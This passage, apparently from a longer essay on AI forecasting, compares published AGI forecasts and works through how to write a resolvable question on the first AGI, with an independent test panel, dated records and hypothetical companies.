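| Portfolio | Machines can do every task | Nobody | When it becomes feasible | Science continues undisrupted | Median 2042 |
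| Portfolio | Machines can do every occupation | Nobody | When it becomes feasible | None stated | Median 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agree that AGI exists | The panel | Year in which a majority agrees | Agreement before 2100 | Experts 2050, or about 2057 without the condition; superforecasters 2047 |
| thezvi | AI can take over AI research | Nobody | When a company has the ability | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
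| thezvi | AI can automate all white-collar work | Nobody | When a company has the ability | Presumably the same | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Playtech | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Each respondent | When it exists | None stated | 46.6% say it exists or will within two years |
| Metaculus, weak question | One system can do four easier tasks | Metaculus | First public report of the system | None stated | Median September 2027 |
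| Metaculus, strong question | One system can do four harder tasks | Metaculus | First public report of the system | None stated | Median November 2030 |
| Kalshi, any company | A company officially announces AGI | Kalshi | Day of the announcement | None stated | 12 cents for "before 2027" |

The two Metaculus rows are a fair comparison of easier and harder tasks, because they share a platform, a month and a rule for the recorded date. The two AI Impacts rows compare wordings within one population. The two AI Futures forecasts come from the same people at the same time, so the lower probability for white-collar work reflects a harder milestone. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters answered the same question, so they disagree about AI or about how the panel will vote.

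Kalshi's price is a forecast of a corporate statement, so it cannot be compared with any other row.

Comparisons between groups are weaker, but one is still informative. The AI Futures forecasters and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel both considered non-physical work. The AI Futures milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", appears to be harder to reach, since the institute requires only that a system beat the 90th-percentile professional. That should make the AI Futures date later, but its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, while the panel's figures imply only a 20% chance by the end of 2039.

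The institute's requirements for a commercial product and a majority vote would add some delay, and its panel answered about six months before METR's report. The AI Futures forecast also leaves out futures with a deliberate slowdown. These differences could reconcile the forecasts only if they added more than a decade between a company having such a system and most of the panel agreeing that it exists, so most of the gap probably comes from disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

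## How can a question on the first AGI be written so that its date means something?

In 2016, two people bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell a dish made mainly from cultured animal products, for less than $100, by the end of 2021. As the deadline approached, nobody could say exactly what counted as "regularly", "sells" or "restaurant", and *Types of specification problems in forecasting* reports that an arbiter had to settle it. The question "When will the first AGI be built?" has the same problem, and "AGI" and "built" are even harder to define.

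### How questions go wrong

Ambiguity is only one of the ways in which a question about AI can fail:

| Failure | How it could affect "When will the first AGI be built?" |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "First", "AGI" and "built" each have several meanings |
| Underspecification | A system passes in English but not in other languages, and the rules don't cover this |
| Spurious resolution | A company trains a system on the test's own answers |
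| Trivial pathway | The date depends on whether anyone pays for the test |
| Badly chosen threshold | "Every task" lets one obscure job delay the date by decades |
| Bad incentives | Forecasters score better by ignoring futures in which nobody can resolve the question |

A spurious resolution satisfies the text of a question but not its purpose. For example, a question about deadly incidents in the South China Sea could resolve to yes because a warship accidentally hit a fishing boat. A trivial pathway makes forecasters study something other than the question's intended subject. If hardly anyone enters a yearly contest for programs that play the video game Angry Birds, forecasters of superhuman play are mostly predicting who will enter.

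Annulment rates give a rough idea of how often questions fail completely. Bosse and colleagues had AI agents draft 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 after other agents checked them for quality, ambiguity and ease of resolution. The paper's sample of 100 had three annulments. Assuming beforehand that every annulment rate is equally likely, the paper estimates a rate of 4/102, or 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.

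That interval includes the 8% that the paper gives for Metaculus without explaining the figure. The result is therefore weak evidence that machines write better questions than people do. The machine-written questions also all covered about three months, whereas an AGI question may stay open for decades. Annulment rates also leave out questions that resolve spuriously, because those questions still get an answer.

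### Rewriting the question

"AGI" is the first word to replace. The forecaster Misha Yagudin knows of at least five ways to define "human-level AGI" for a forecast, according to *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023). The new question instead asks when a system will be able to do most of the paid work that people do at a computer. To test this, a panel draws 200 tasks at random from many occupations, and experienced workers judge the results without knowing who produced them. To pass, the system needs at least 180 acceptable results. A quarter of the tasks depend on something the system learned at least two weeks earlier in the test, so a system that can't retain new information can get at most 150.

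A system just below the threshold can pass by luck. One that could do 88% of all such tasks would have about a 22% chance of reaching 180 on one random draw, and about a 70% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. Requiring it to pass two separate draws reduces the chance to about 5% per attempt. A system that could do 95% of the tasks would almost certainly pass both.

The developer has to submit the model together with its prompts and software, because the software can greatly affect the score, as it did for Astra on ARC-AGI-3. The system can use the internet and ordinary office programs, but nobody may help it. It may contain any number of specialised programs. The panel draws the tasks only after submission, so a bundle of programs that passes has shown general ability, and the panel doesn't have to decide whether it is "unified".

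The date AGI was "built" becomes the month in which the developer completed the version that passed. A question in *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, sets a precedent. It asks when AI will reach 95% on RobustBench, a test of resistance to misleading inputs, and resolves to the date when someone builds a model that could reach that score, even if the score appears on the leaderboard later. A month is probably as precise as the evidence will allow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, which checks a survey's predictions for 32 AI milestones, calls it "hard and subjective" to work out exactly when AI first achieved something.

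The resolver needs enough access to run the system and inspect dated records. The Open Philanthropy list proposes a "resolution council" to judge questions that no published source can answer. Here, the council is a panel of seven people, drawn at random from a larger pool so that a company can't easily influence them in advance.

"First" is harder to check, because the panel would have to show that no earlier system existed. Bosse and colleagues found that some of the hardest questions to resolve were those that required confirming that an obscure event had not happened. The panel can't search every private laboratory, so the rules give developers two years to come forward with older systems. A developer that wants to keep its system secret until it comes forward can publish a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the system's files. The code doesn't reveal what is in the files,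 but it changes if anyone alters them. The panel can later recompute the code from a saved copy to confirm that the same files existed when the developer published the code.

The question should have no conditions, so that wars, new laws and deliberate slowdowns can all make its date later. If it assumed no slowdown, the platform would have to annul it if one occurred. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* describes a similar problem with forecasts of danger. A high forecast may lead people to reduce the danger, and a forecast that assumed they would do nothing could then never resolve.

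### The finished text

Metaculus' *QUESTION TEMPLATE* separates the criteria from the sources, the fine print and a log of changes. A similar layout works here:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Title | When will a developer complete the first AI system that passes a broad test of computer-based work? |
| Possible answers | Any month from January 2025 to December 2060, or "later or never". The answer can be earlier than the day the question opens. |
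| Test | The system must produce acceptable work on at least 180 of 200 tasks, in each of two random draws. The tasks come from computer-based occupations as they existed in 2026. In each draw, 50 tasks require something the system learned at least two weeks earlier. |
| System | The developer submits the model, prompts and software together, and changes nothing during the test. No person may help the system, which may cost at most five times as much as a human worker. Each developer may submit one system every six months. |
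| Recorded date | The month in which the developer completed the version that passed. If the records show only a longer period, the panel enters its midpoint. |
| Resolver | Seven panelists with no financial interest in the result. Five must agree that the test was fair and the records are genuine. |
| Evidence | The panel's own test results and the developer's dated records. A developer's statement is not enough. |
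| Older systems | For two years after the first positive ruling, any developer may submit a saved copy of an older system. If it passes, its date replaces the current answer. The answer then becomes final. |
| Missing tests | The panel tests the strongest system it can obtain every year, even if nobody claims that it would pass. If the panel can't run a test for two years, five members may accept a system that each considers at least 95% likely to pass. |
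| Conditions | None. |
| Change log | The platform lists every clarification with its date and reason. It may not change the test after the question opens. |

### Two companies take the test

Larkfield, the invented laboratory, announces its system in November 2030 and submits the version it completed in March. The system passes both draws, and the panel rules in January 2031. The provisional answer is March 2030. If the system had needed software that engineers added in May, the answer would have been May.

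In May 2031, Calder reveals its older system and submits a saved copy, with records showing that the system was complete in January 2030. The copy passes, so the answer changes to January 2030 and becomes final in January 2033. If Calder had waited until February 2033, the answer would have stayed at March 2030, even though the older system would then be publicly known.

Suppose a third invented company, Varley, announces an AGI in August 2029 and publishes impressive results on ordinary office work. The panel tests the system on 200 tasks and accepts its work on 144. These include 141 of the 150 ordinary tasks, or 94%, but only three of the 50 that rely on earlier learning. The announcement was premature, and the question stays open. It would also stay open if Varley refused to submit the system. A question that could be resolved by a credible statement from the developer might have been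 dated August 2029.

### What the repairs cost

Precise tests can become unusable over time. If a question names four fixed tests, and each has an independent 3% chance a year of becoming unusable, the chance that all four still work after ten years is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. Drawing new tasks avoids some of this problem, but someone has to pay for the test every year.

A less obvious problem would arise if the panel updated the list of occupations. Jobs that AI had taken over would drop out, leaving a test made up increasingly of work that AI still couldn't do, so the threshold could keep rising as AI improved. *AI safety forecasting questions* avoids this by measuring automation against the work people did in 2023. The finished text fixes the occupations in 2026 for the same reason, although some of their tasks may be outdated by 2045.

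Another way to deal with ageing definitions is to number their versions. Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines*, written for a dictionary of AI forecasting terms, use the same version-numbering system as software. A platform could open a second edition of the question with a better test while the first continued under its original rules. Forecasters would then know which test they had agreed to, though readers would have two "first AGI" dates to compare.

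Panels are slow. The human expert in Bosse and colleagues' study took an average of 13 minutes to resolve a question with AI assistance, while this test would take at least two weeks, plus the time to grade up to 400 pieces of work. Panels are also subjective, and a stricter voting rule reduces wrongful acceptances but increases wrongful rejections. If each of the seven members independently had an 80% chance of being right, a simple majority would wrongly accept an unqualified system 3.3% of the time and wrongly reject a qualified one equally often. Requiring five votes would lower wrongful acceptances to 0.5% but raise wrongful rejections to 15%. In practice, the members would see the same evidence and might all make the same mistake.

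Long rules are easy to misread, and few forecasters will study all eleven rows of the table. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes a Kalshi market in which many traders lost money because of such a problem. A commenter argues that unambiguous criteria that also match the headline question are very hard to write, and that demanding as much precision as Metaculus does would discourage many people from writing questions.

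Metaculus tells moderators to check that a question's title doesn't claim more or less than its criteria, so the finished title doesn't mention AGI. Fewer people will notice the question without that term, and journalists may add it anyway.

The two-year wait for older systems delays everyone's final score, and its value depends on how long secrets last. If the remaining lag follows the exponential distribution from the worked example, with a mean of one year, a one-year wait would catch 63% of the older systems that were still secret at the first ruling. Two years would catch 86%, and five years 99%. Gaining the last 13 percentage points doesn't seem worth three more years of waiting, but a forecaster who expects secrets to last longer might reasonably disagree.

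### One date or several

Metaculus recommends replacing a vague question with several specific ones. Instead of asking whether the United States will decline as a world power, for example, a writer could ask about its rank by GDP, the role of the dollar and its public debt. The AGI question could similarly become three:

- In which month will a developer complete the first system that passes the test?
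- In which month will the public first see a report of test results for any system that the panel later confirms would pass?
- How many months will separate those two dates?

For Larkfield alone, the answers are March 2030, November 2030 and eight months. Calder's disclosure changes the first answer to January 2030 and the third to ten months. The second question asks about published evidence because Metaculus warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, since such questions often lead to vague statements and arguments.

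The third question adds information because forecasts for the two dates don't determine the forecast for the lag. Suppose a forecaster thinks development is equally likely in 2030 and 2031, and publication is equally likely in 2032 and 2033. The forecaster might expect a lag of two years whichever year development comes, or a lag of three years if it comes in 2030 and one year if it comes in 2031. The average lag is two years both ways, but only the second forecast includes a chance that development stays secret for three years.

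Separate questions also show where people disagree. Two forecasters who give the same development date but different public dates agree about the pace of research and disagree about secrecy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly points out that forecasters can expect the same benchmark scores and still give different dates for human-level AI, because they disagree about how much the scores reveal. A fourth question about an ordinary benchmark could show whether forecasters disagree about the scores themselves or about what they reveal.

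*AI safety forecasting questions* already contains several questions about gaps. One asks how long it will take, after someone first creates an AI that could automate 65% of current labour, for an equally capable program to become free and open-source. The list marks this question as one that may be impossible to resolve. Two others ask how many AI companies will have let a particular outside group examine a model before release, and how many the public will know to have done so. The list marks only the question about public knowledge as suitable for a forecasting tournament. The development question above also depends on facts that may not be public, so it needs a panel with access to private records.

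Metaculus can put related questions on one page, where forecasters can more easily see whether their answers conflict. Its checklist advises writers to copy the criteria into each question instead of linking to them, since people who don't reread the criteria may miss an ambiguity. But a set of questions takes more work to write and resolve than a single one, and *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* warns that very similar questions grouped together can be dull to forecast.

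The lag question also has a bias that better wording can't remove. If the first AGI stays secret until after the answers become final, the panel will have recorded the lag of a later system, so the longest lags will tend to go unrecorded.
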